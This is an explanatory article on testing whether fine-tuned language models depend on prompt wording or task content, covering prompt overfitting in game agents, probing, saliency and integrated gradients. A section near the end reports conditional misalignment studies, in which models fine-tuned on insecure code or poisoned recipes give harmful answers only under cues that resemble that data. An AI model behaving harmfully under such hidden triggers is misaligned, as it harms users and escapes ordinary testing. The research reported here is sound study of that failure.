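# Testing whether fine-tuned language models rely on prompt wording or task content

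## What it means for a model to rely on wording or on content

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a narrower task, such as sorting reviews or choosing moves in a game. A fine-tuned model usually scores well on its task, but the score does not show whether the model learned the task or learned to respond to the particular wording its trainers used. To tell the two apart, researchers reword the prompt, score its parts, compare the model's internal states across wordings, and alter those states to see how this affects the output.

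*Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues, 2020) introduced TextWorld Commonsense (TWC), a text game in which an agent tidies a house. In one example, the agent is in a kitchen where the fridge and oven are empty, an open cupboard holds a bottle of cold water, and a clean mug stands on the dining table. The agent is carrying nothing, and its goal is to clean the kitchen. It can close the fridge, cupboard or oven, or take the bottle or the mug.

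One way of writing this down labels each kind of information: "Possible actions of the agent", then "Goal", "Observation" and "Inventory". Another keeps the same sentences in the same order but wraps each part in a pair of tags, as in an XML file, so that "Begin Goal" comes before "clean the Kitchen" and "End Goal" after it. A person would choose the same action either way. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, trained a 780-million-parameter model on the labelled version and then tested it on others. In their sample runs, the agent needed the fewest actions with the labels. With the tags, it looped four times between two actions before moving on to the right ones.

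The two versions have the same task content, meaning the information in a prompt that determines the right answer. They differ in prompt formulation, a fixed way of expressing that content through wording, order, labels and delimiters. A model relies on a feature of the prompt if changing only that feature would change the model's output. Aissi and colleagues use the term "prompt overfitting" for a failure in which a fine-tuned model does significantly better on a formulation from its training than on another that carries the same information. They suspected this failure here, but one looping run is only anecdotal evidence of it.

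### From prompt to action

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Successive layers update these vectors, mixing in information from other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides the model into an upstream system that maps the input to a hidden state and a downstream system that maps the hidden state to an output. Anything in the prompt that affects the output must do so through hidden states, so researchers look there for traces of wording and content.

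The choice of which token's state to examine matters. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder processes the whole prompt, so even the first token's state can reflect everything after it. In a decoder-only model, each state draws only on the tokens up to that point, so the first token's state contains no information about the rest of the prompt.

The agents in question do not write out their moves freely. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, had the model score every available action by multiplying together the probabilities it gives to the action's tokens, one after another. Long actions lose out in such a product, because each further token multiplies in another number below one. Aissi and colleagues therefore take a root that depends on the length of the action, and then divide by the total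 over all actions:

$$\pi(a \mid p) = \frac{P(a \mid p)^{1/|a|}}{\sum_{a'} P(a' \mid p)^{1/|a'|}}$$

Here *p* is the prompt, *a* is an action and |*a*| is its number of tokens. If every token had probability one half, a two-token action would score 0.25 and a six-token action about 0.016 without the root, but with it both would score 0.5. The model can only pick from the list, so if it fails under a new formulation, it has ranked the actions differently rather than garbled its answer.

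A gradient is the rate at which an output number changes as another number changes. Training uses gradients with respect to the model's weights to find which way to adjust them. Researchers also calculate gradients with respect to the prompt's tokens to get saliency scores, which they use to estimate how much each token matters.

Trainers can fine-tune a model with examples or with rewards. With examples, they adjust the weights to make an expert's moves more probable. With rewards, the model plays the game and receives a score, and an algorithm raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Carta et al. and Aissi et al. both use such an algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

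If the prompt's wording never varies during training, neither method trains the model to separate the task from that wording. A policy that works only with the familiar labels scores the same in training as one that would work with any labels. Carta and colleagues chose a single "arbitrary and simple" template and expected the model to adapt to it during fine-tuning, but the model might adapt so closely that it comes to depend on that template.

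### Encoding, sensitivity and dependence

People often confuse three claims about a model: that it encodes a feature of its prompt, that its output changes when that feature changes, and that it relies on the feature to do the task.

A model encodes a feature if someone can read the feature from its hidden states, typically by training a small classifier called a probe. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes for properties such as tense did about equally well whether or not the model's training task required the property. A model that reads tagged prompts will almost certainly encode the tags somewhere, so encoding them is not by itself a sign of overfitting.

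A model's output is sensitive to a feature if changing the feature changes the output, though the change can be too small to matter. For example, if removing a tag lowers the probability of taking the mug from 0.80 to 0.78, the output is sensitive to the tag, but taking the mug is still the agent's most likely action.

Dependence is stronger because it requires the model to use the feature to get the task right. Changing the feature alone then changes which action the model chooses and therefore whether it succeeds. In other words, dependence is reliance where the output is task success. Harding similarly distinguishes a hidden state that carries information about a property from a system that uses this information to perform a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the resulting explanations less general. That may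 be a drawback for a theory of representation, but the question of what a tidying agent uses to tidy concerns only one task.

Experiments show that a probe can read information from a model's hidden states that the model does not use in its predictions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an older model that predicts words from their context. A probe on its hidden states could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing the directions in the hidden states that carried this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 89.7%. The probe could read both properties, but only part of speech mattered to the prediction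 at that point in the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

A more recent study separates sensitivity from the other two. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a probe for the truth of factual statements in Gemma-2-9B and split the model's hidden states into thousands of component features. They ranked these features once by how closely they align with the probe, and once by how strongly the gradient links them to the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, while removing features that ranked high only on the probe list flipped about 6 percent.

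In a run of 800 statements, though, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". This is good evidence that the features affect the answer, but weaker evidence that the model uses them to tell true statements from false ones, as dependence would require. The result also comes from only one probe on one model.

A model can also still use a feature even if a probe fails to detect it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that replacing certain middle-layer hidden states in image models that count objects changed the predicted count, even though probes could recover little about the count from those states.

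### Where wording and content overlap

Wording and content are harder to separate than they appear in the kitchen example. Without the label "Goal", "clean the Kitchen" could be a goal, an available action or a remark about what someone else is doing. Order can serve the same purpose as a label, since in a prompt without headings, position may be the only sign of which sentence is the instruction.

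Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to think about this. They describe a feature by two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the right answer would change if the feature took a different value.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks it, and that has a different answer, would produce the answer in question.

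A director's name in a film review is low on both necessity and sufficiency, since swapping it doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. The word "not" is high on necessity and low on sufficiency, since removing it often changes the right answer, but the word alone does little to determine that answer. The angle brackets around a tag seem to be low on both, like the director's name. The label "Goal" is closer to "not", at least where nothing else marks the goal, so a model whose output changes when that label is removed may be behaving correctly. A model should be expected to ignore a change only when the changed feature is irrelevant to the answer.

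Instructions are even harder to classify as wording or content, because they are wording that also tells the model what to do. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) describes training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using more than 30 hand-written templates. The models often learned as fast from misleading or irrelevant instructions as from good ones. They may have ignored what the instructions meant, or the training examples may have made the task clear enough without them.

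Even grammar carries some meaning, and Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that syntax and meaning are difficult to separate completely. They use sentence patterns, defined as fixed sequences of parts of speech, because one pattern can carry many meanings. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts in which each type of fact had its own pattern. When they replaced key words with antonyms, accuracy stayed at 0.90 or above in all three model sizes, about the same as with synonyms. The nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" also still drew the answer "France", but it is weaker evidence that the models relied on sentence patterns, because accuracy was only 0.13 to 0.24 when random words filled the pattern.

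A model may also use neither the wording nor most of the content, and answer from knowledge stored in its weights. It does not need much of a sentence to connect Paris with France, for example. Shaib and colleagues partly tested this by putting the same pairs of names into a pattern belonging to another type of fact. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42, so knowledge of the names was not enough by itself.

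TWC is designed to test stored knowledge. The game places objects at random and, as *Commonsense Knowledge from Scene Graphs for Textual Environments* (2022) explains, never specifies where each one belongs, so the agent has to supply that knowledge. The list of actions also repeats much of the scene. For example, "take clean mug from dining table" names both the mug and its location. An agent could therefore ignore the observation and still make a sensible move, and this would not show whether it relies on the wording.

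### The environments, prompts and models of Aissi and colleagues

Most of the tests have been tried together on one set of agents, which play two text games. Aissi and colleagues published their study of these agents in the *Findings of NAACL* in April 2025.

The first is the medium level of TWC (TWC-Medium), with two or three objects in a single room. Murugesan and colleagues had annotators check which locations the game accepts as proper for objects, and the annotators agreed with the game in 669 of 700 judgements. Aissi and colleagues did not use the easy level as their main test because Flan-T5 models already succeeded in 73 to 90 percent of its games without fine-tuning.

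Carta and colleagues built the second game, BabyAI-Text. An agent moves around a grid with six commands (turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop, toggle) and reads observations such as "You see a purple box 2 steps left". The six commands are the same at every step, so the agent cannot learn anything about the scene from them. An agent that ignores the observations cannot succeed by common sense alone, which makes BabyAI-Text the stricter test of whether an agent uses content.

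In TWC-Medium the prompts take five forms:

| Formulation | Order of the parts | How the prompt marks them | Added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | actions, goal, observation, inventory | labels and line breaks | none |
| P1 | goal, inventory, observation, actions | labels and line breaks | none |
| P2 | actions, goal, observation, inventory | opening and closing tags | none |
| P3 | actions, goal, observation, inventory | running prose | an introduction about a messy house |
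| P4 | goal, observation, inventory, actions | new labels such as "What you see" | the same introduction, under "Context" |

Aissi and colleagues assume that all formulations preserve information, meaning that the best possible policy would earn the same reward under any of them. This can be true even if some formulations contain extra help. The introduction in P3 and P4 includes an instruction to look for things that are out of place and put them in their proper location, while P0 to P2 contain only the instruction to clean the kitchen. The best possible policy would not need this hint, but an untrained model might. A change in success between P0 and P3 could therefore come from the new wording or the added content, so comparing P0 with P2 better isolates the effect of wording. The printed examples for BabyAI-Text don't help to check whether the formulations match in content, because the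 goal is a purple box in P0 and P1 and a grey box in P2 and P3, probably by mistake.

The models are Flan-T5 with 78 million, 780 million and 2.7 billion parameters, which has an encoder and a decoder, and the decoder-only GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) and Llama (7 billion). The main comparison covers the two smaller Flan-T5 models and GPT-Neo, under four training conditions:

- no fine-tuning at all;
- PPO on P0 only;
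- PPO on P0 to P3, with one formulation drawn at random for each run of the game;
- PPO on P0 only, plus contrastive regularisation, an added loss that pulls together the hidden states of the same content in different formulations.

In the contrastive condition, the model receives reward only under P0, but the added loss uses prompts in all of P0 to P3, so none of these formulations is new to it. For either of the last two conditions, only P4, which Aissi and colleagues held out of training, tests an unfamiliar wording. Each fine-tuning run lasted 500,000 steps, with five random seeds. The experiments included Flan-T5 2.7B and Llama 7B only in TWC and only with training on P0.

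All of these models are small and old by 2026 standards. Aissi and colleagues say compute limited them to these models; their experiments took 10,800 hours on A100 GPUs and 6,400 hours on older V100s. Experiments on these agents can show that prompt overfitting happens and what accompanies it inside a model, but they are poor evidence of how common it is in much larger models with more varied training.

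## Rewording the prompt while keeping the task the same

The most direct way to find out whether a model relies on wording is to change the wording and see whether the model still succeeds. This test needs no access to hidden states, so researchers can also run it on commercial models. It has four steps:

1. Write several formulations that carry the same task content.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on the same tasks in each formulation.
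3. Compare the success rates, and check that the differences are larger than chance would produce.
4. Repeat the comparison with the model as it was before fine-tuning, and subtract the differences it already had.

Language models can be sensitive to wording even before fine-tuning, so researchers have to measure each model's initial sensitivity. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that small formatting changes can substantially alter a model's output, in large models as well as small ones. But in Webson and Pavlick's 2021 experiments, misleading instructions often made little difference.

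### What counts as prompt overfitting

Aissi and colleagues start with a set of formulations that preserve information, and a policy π (the model's rule for choosing actions) trained on one of them, $P_i$. The policy shows prompt overfitting if the set contains another formulation $P_j$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi, P_i] > \mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi, P_j]$$

by a significant margin. Here *R* is the total reward from one run of the game, and the expectation is its average over many runs.

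Under this definition, a model counts as overfitted if it does badly on just one formulation. Testing fifty formulations is therefore more likely to find overfitting than testing four, and a pass applies only to the formulations tested. The definition also doesn't consider how the model performed before fine-tuning, so a model that handled tags badly from the start would count as overfitted even if fine-tuning on labels didn't change that.

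### Success rates before and after training

The two largest models in the study, both trained only on the labelled formulation P0, had these success rates in TWC, the tidying game:

| Model | P0 (labels) | P1 (reordered) | P2 (tags) | P3 (running prose) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Flan-T5 2.7B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Both models did best on the formulation they trained on. The new order hurt Llama most, while the running prose hurt Flan-T5 most, so neither formulation is the hardest for both models. Aissi and colleagues also trained smaller models on P1, P2 or P3 alone and again found prompt overfitting. This makes it unlikely that P0 did best just because it is easy to read.

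For the two smaller Flan-T5 models, there are also mean success rates across P0 to P3 under different training conditions:

| Model and game | Untrained | Trained on P0 | Trained on P0 to P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78M, TWC-Medium | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 780M, TWC-Medium | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 78M, BabyAI-Text | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 780M, BabyAI-Text | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Aissi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning induces only "superficial updates", but these means suggest a milder conclusion. In TWC-Medium, the 78M model's mean over the four formulations was 0.80 after training. Even if it won every game under P0, it must have averaged at least 0.73 on the other three. Before training, its average over all four was 0.28, so most of what it learned under one wording carried over to the others. In BabyAI-Text, the grid game, the same calculation gives the 780M model a minimum of only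 0.51 on the unfamiliar formulations, compared with an untrained mean of 0.41, so much less may have carried over.

Training on all four formulations made success more even, though the models did not reach the peak that they reached on P0 when they trained on P0 alone. It also did not fully prepare them for a fifth wording. On the held-out P4, the 78M model succeeded in 77 percent of games and the 780M model in 80 percent, below their means of 88 and 87 percent on the familiar four. (Contrastive regularisation did better on P4.)

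### Telling a gap from chance

A success rate is an estimate from a limited number of games, so two formulations will rarely give exactly the same rate, even if the model handles them equally well. Aissi and colleagues use a chi-squared test to decide whether the rates really differ. The test assumes that the true success rate is the same in every formulation, and works out how many successes and failures each formulation should then have produced. It compares these expected counts *E* with the observed counts *O*:

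$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O - E)^2}{E}$$

The p-value is the probability of getting a total at least this large if the true rates were equal. Aissi and colleagues treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that success depends on the formulation.

They do not report how many test games they ran, so suppose there were 100 per formulation. Llama 7B would then have won 90 games with P0 and 72 with P1, or 162 out of 200. If the two formulations were equivalent, each should have produced 81 successes and 19 failures. All four counts miss by 9, so

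$$\chi^2 = 2 \times \frac{9^2}{81} + 2 \times \frac{9^2}{19} \approx 2.0 + 8.5 = 10.5$$

With two formulations, a total above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. A total of 10.5 gives a p-value of about 0.001, so chance would be a poor explanation for this gap.

Flan-T5 2.7B had 93 successes under P0 and 89 under P1. The total is about 1.0 and the p-value about 0.32, so the test does not reject equal success rates. The reordering may still have made a difference, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from about minus 4 to plus 12 percentage points, a range that includes both no effect and a fairly large one. Differences are harder to detect in smaller samples. With only 20 games per formulation, 18 successes against 14 would give a p-value of 0.11, even though the gap of 20 points is larger than Llama's.

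The same caution applies to the high p-values in the study. The p-value of 0.99 for the models trained on P0 to P3 in TWC-Medium does not mean that the wordings are 99 percent certain to be equivalent. To show equivalence, a researcher would have to decide in advance what gap is too small to matter, say 5 points, and then run enough games to show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin.

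### Subtracting the gap that was already there

A significant gap after training may be older than the training. To find out what fine-tuning added, a researcher can subtract the gap of the untrained model, where *s* is the success rate:

$$\text{added gap} = \left[s_{\text{after}}(P_0) - s_{\text{after}}(P_j)\right] - \left[s_{\text{before}}(P_0) - s_{\text{before}}(P_j)\right]$$

Aissi and colleagues give no untrained scores for Llama 7B or Flan-T5 2.7B, so their results show that these models do better on the training formulation, but not how much of this comes from fine-tuning. For example, Llama's gap between P0 and P1 is 0.18 after training. If the untrained model had hypothetically scored 0.35 on P0 and 0.30 on P1, the gap would have been 0.05 before training, and fine-tuning would have added 0.13.

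The evidence is better for the smaller models. In TWC-Medium, the 78M model's success differed between formulations both before training (p = 0.0007) and after training on P0 (p = 0.0001). The 780M model showed no significant difference before training (p = 0.99) and a borderline one afterwards (p = 0.045). In BabyAI-Text, its p-value fell from 0.99 before training to 0.0015 afterwards. Among the models measured both before and after training, the 780M model is therefore the clearest case of fine-tuning creating a gap.

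A weak model has less room to show a gap between formulations. Switching formulation can lower the win rate by 40 points for a model that wins 90 percent of its games, but not for one that wins 38 percent. Some of the growth in the gap may therefore come from the higher starting win rate.

Aissi and colleagues also give untrained scores for each formulation, but only on the easy level of TWC:

| Untrained model | P0 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
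|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Flan-T5 780M | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

P0 was the worst formulation for both models here. If it was also the worst at the medium level, subtracting the gap from before fine-tuning would make the effect of fine-tuning on P0 look larger, because training would have turned the worst formulation into the best.

P3's introduction includes a hint to put away things that are out of place, which may give that formulation an advantage. These scores are consistent with that, since both untrained models did better with P3 than with P0, by 10 and 5 points. However, they also did better with P1, by 8 and 7 points, and P1 only changes the order. The hint may have helped, but it isn't needed to explain the difference. Adding the same introduction to P0 and testing again would show whether the hint helps.

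If the hint does help, the drop from P0 to P3 after training understates the effect of the wording. Flan-T5 2.7B's score fell from 0.93 to 0.74 even though the prompt contained more information about what to do.

### Paraphrased instructions

Fine-tuning on a single wording does not always make a model more sensitive to wording. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) compared the sensitivity of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters before and after fine-tuning. The models judged whether a passage answers a search query. Choi fine-tuned them on one instruction and tested them on ten paraphrases of it. Choi measured sensitivity as the standard deviation, across the paraphrases, of a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1.

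In the 1.7B model, this spread fell from 0.091 to 0.027 or 0.030, depending on which of two training instructions Choi used. In the 4B model, it fell from 0.033 to 0.014 or 0.015. In the 8B model, it fell from 0.013 to 0.009 with the short instruction but rose to 0.019 with the more detailed one. Choi resampled the test queries 10,000 times, using the same sample for every instruction, to see how much the choice of queries could account for such changes. Neither change in the 8B model was distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two training instructions was.

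This conflicts with the findings of Aissi and colleagues less than it first appears, because all ten paraphrases were new to the fine-tuned models. The spread in results across them therefore does not show whether the models did even better on their own training instruction. A second dataset, of product searches, allows this check because two of its ten test instructions, E1 and E10, were also used as training instructions.

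Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 64.8 percent on E1, about 0.9 points below its average on the other nine. After fine-tuning on E1, it reached 70.3 percent, about 3.4 points above its average on the others, so E1 gained 4.3 points relative to them. But the copy that Choi fine-tuned on E10 also improved on E1, to 68.8 percent. Only 1.5 points of the gain are therefore specific to training on E1, and the same comparison for E10 gives 1.3 points. Accuracy varied by up to 0.9 points between the three training runs in each condition, so this is at most a small effect.

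Comparing with a second trained copy is a useful addition to the four steps because some wordings may become easier after any fine-tuning on the task. Subtracting only the untrained model's gap would wrongly count this as reliance on the training prompt.

Choi also found that the scoring method can change the conclusion. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its answers to the product searches, the spread rose after fine-tuning, from 0.012 to 0.014 or 0.017. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers, the spread fell from 0.014 to 0.012 or stayed at 0.014. Badly formatted answers cannot explain the difference, since more than 99.8 percent of the written answers were valid. Before-and-after comparisons should therefore use the same scoring method.

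### Renamed actions

Much larger drops appear when researchers rename the actions available to an agent. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, studied agents trained on recordings of stronger models at work. They changed only the names of the actions, keeping the tasks, the observations and the effects of each action the same. One version used synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and another used meaningless symbols with a description of what each one does.

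AgentLM-70B, an agent trained on such recordings, scored 50.2 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. With the new names it scored 2.3 and 0. GPT-3.5, which did not have this training, went from 46.0 to 56.4 and 50.5, so the renamed task was not harder in itself. Still, these are two different models. The comparison of Qwen3-14B before and after fine-tuning is better evidence (the columns for new names average both versions):

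| Environment | Before, old names | Before, new names | After, old names | After, new names | Gap added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 54.6 | 50.8 | 81.2 | 60.0 | 17.4 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 50.5 | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 11.5 |
| WebShop | 9.6 | 9.6 | 88.9 | 82.9 | 5.9 |
| BabyAI | 84.7 | 81.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 1.8 |

In WebShop, the model kept nearly all of its large improvement under the new names. In ALFWorld, fine-tuning raised its performance by 4.5 points with the old names but lowered it by 7 points with the new ones, a drop that testing with only the old names would have missed.

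Some of the fine-tuned agents kept writing "click" when the prompt allowed only "find" and "press", or "go to" after the environment had repeatedly rejected it. The agents of Aissi and colleagues could not make this mistake because they chose their actions from a list. Part of the drop that Gu and colleagues measured may therefore come from invalid commands rather than poor decisions about what to do next.

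Gu and colleagues also offered agents both the old and new names for each action and counted how often they used each. They report the ratio of old-name to new-name uses, averaged over tasks, where 1 means no preference. AgentLM-70B had a ratio of 9.9 in ALFWorld, where its success fell only moderately without the old names, from 50 to 45 and 35. In WebShop, where its success collapsed, the ratio was 0.93. An agent's preference for a familiar name therefore does not reliably predict how well it performs without that name.

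### Prompts in reinforcement learning

Agents trained by reward have had fewer tests of this kind. *RLPR* (2025) reports a related test, which compares three prompt templates during reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-3B. Performance with one training method, VeriFree, dropped by 8 points under one of the templates, while performance with the paper's proposed method stayed steady. This shows how the choice of template affects learning, but not how a trained model performs with a template it has not seen.

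Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested trained agents in entirely different environments. After training in BabyAI, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 67.0 to 88.8 there but fell from 28.6 to 10.3 in WebShop. The 3B model, after the same training, rose from 15.3 to 28.4 in WebShop. Neither WebShop result can be attributed to wording, because the tasks, the knowledge they require and the format of the actions all changed too. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* reports that text similarity was not a primary factor in how well agents transfer to new domains.

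### Keeping the wording and changing the content

Rewording the prompt can reveal that a model fails without the familiar wording. But a model that still succeeds may not be using the task content, since it might be answering from stored knowledge or from a clue that all the wordings share. The reverse test keeps the wording fixed and changes the content.

BabyAI-Text is well suited to testing whether an agent uses its goal. In one scene, a purple box is two steps to the left and a grey key is two steps to the right. If the goal is the purple box, the agent should turn left. If the researcher replaces "purple box" with "grey key" and changes nothing else, it should turn right. An agent that turns left both times is not using the goal.

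Researchers can also delete content, but the result is harder to interpret. If the prompt omits the goal, an agent may fail because it needed the goal or because the prompt is unfamiliar. An agent that succeeds as often as before evidently did not need the deleted content.

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) ran an experiment close to the deletion test. They deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in instructions and left the rest of each prompt unchanged. Qwen-2.5 7B scored 74.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, whether its training instructions were all intact or all damaged. When the test instructions were damaged, it scored 68.9 after training on intact instructions and 69.2 after training on damaged ones. Intact training instructions evidently mattered little for this benchmark. However, the prompts contained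 five worked examples, which may have made the task clear without an instruction.

A harsher version of the converse test keeps a familiar word but pairs it with the wrong answer. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, tested this on models that call software tools, such as a weather forecast. They added a cheaper or faster equivalent of the originally correct tool under a new name and had the user ask for the cheaper or faster option, which made the tool with the familiar name the wrong choice.

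Rewording the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 63.7 to 24.2 percent before reinforcement learning and from 73.3 to 29.3 percent after it. The training widened the drop by only 4.5 points, from 39.5 to 44.0, so most of the drop after training is not evidence of overfitting. The newer Qwen3.5-4B, after the same training, scored 84.8 percent with both the original and the reworded prompts.

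In another version the user stated no preference, and the trained Qwen2.5-3B both chose the cheaper or faster tool and called it correctly only 20.9 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because the familiar tool can still complete the task and the request doesn't rule it out.

Tajdini and colleagues also tested AgentLM on WebShop, this time using the 7B model. Replacing "search" and "click" with synonyms cut its reward from 78.9 to 5.5, much as Gu and colleagues had found. Swapping the two names, so that each suggested the other action, cut the reward to zero, both for this model and for a copy that had learned to handle the synonyms. The synonyms are the fairer test, because a button labelled "search" that clicks would mislead many people too. Swapping the names makes the prompt contradict itself, and a model that follows a word's ordinary meaning is using a kind of content.

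### Traits that appear only under certain cues

All of these tests depend on the researcher trying the right prompts, and work on emergent misalignment shows how much an ordinary set can miss. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns a narrow bad habit in fine-tuning, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly on unrelated questions, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

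Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked the models general questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" On these questions, the harmless data nearly eliminated misalignment. With up to 90 percent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1 percent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

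They then asked the same questions but added an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding data. For models trained with only 20 percent insecure code, the share of misaligned answers was now 22.3 percent for GPT-4o and 31.2 percent for GPT-4.1. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning the bad behaviour appears only when the prompt shares features with the harmful training data.

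Ten ordinary paraphrases of the questions would probably have missed the effect of wording, because the rate of misaligned answers would have been close to zero for all of them and a chi-squared test would have found no difference. A researcher who knows what was in the training data should therefore include prompts worded like each part of it, even if users are unlikely to phrase the question that way.

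The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The question about a quick buck drew no misaligned answers, but when "in the maritime industry" was added, 4.3 percent of answers were misaligned. A remark about being bored on a road trip also drew none, but when the trip was a fishing trip, 8.7 percent were misaligned. The maritime version is a different question, so the answer should change, but it should not become harmful. A test that scored only whether the answer changed would not distinguish an appropriate change from a harmful one.

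## Scoring parts of the prompt with gradients

Saliency scores cover the whole prompt at once, so the researcher doesn't have to guess which changes to try. The researcher checks whether the high scores fall on the goal, the list of actions or the words of the template. Computing the scores requires access to the model's weights but not a second version of the prompt.

### From the plain gradient to integrated gradients

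The simplest score is the gradient itself. Nobody can make the word "mug" slightly larger, but before the first layer the model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and the numbers in that vector can change by any amount. Let *x* stand for all the embedding numbers in a prompt and *F*(*x*) for the output to explain, for example the probability of taking the mug. If a researcher changes each number $x_i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$, then

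$$F(x+\delta) \approx F(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

A large gradient $\partial F / \partial x_i$ means that a small nudge to $x_i$ would change the output a lot. It doesn't show how much $x_i$ contributes at its present value. To estimate that, researchers often multiply the gradient by the input. Setting $\delta_i = -x_i$ removes $x_i$ entirely, and the formula then predicts that the output will fall by

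$$x_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that this score implicitly compares the input with an input of all zeros. It also assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to zero, which is often false in a neural network.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input, *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though setting *x* to 0 would cut the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, when a language model is already confident in an action, the evidence for it in the prompt can score close to zero because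 more evidence would barely raise the action's probability.

Their solution, integrated gradients, is to average the gradient over a straight path from a neutral baseline input *x*′ to the real one, and then multiply by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

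The match is no accident. Let *g*(α) be the output at a point α of the way along the path. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives *g*(1) − *g*(0), which is the output on the real prompt minus the output on the baseline. Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the scores. Therefore

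$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property "completeness", and it means each score measures how much a token contributed to the change in output. If the probability of taking the mug is 0.8 with the real prompt and 0.2 with the baseline, the scores add up to 0.6. A token that scores 0.15 accounts for a quarter of the rise, and a token with a negative score lowered the probability. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps, typically 20 to 300 according to Sundararajan and colleagues. If the scores don't add up to the change in output, there were too few steps.

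Completeness alone doesn't determine the scores, because a total can be split among a hundred tokens in infinitely many ways. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that researchers therefore add requirements, such as that an input with no effect on the function should score zero and that two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values should score the same. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the straight path always treats interchangeable inputs equally. But according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so they don't show that integrated gradients are the only reasonable choice.

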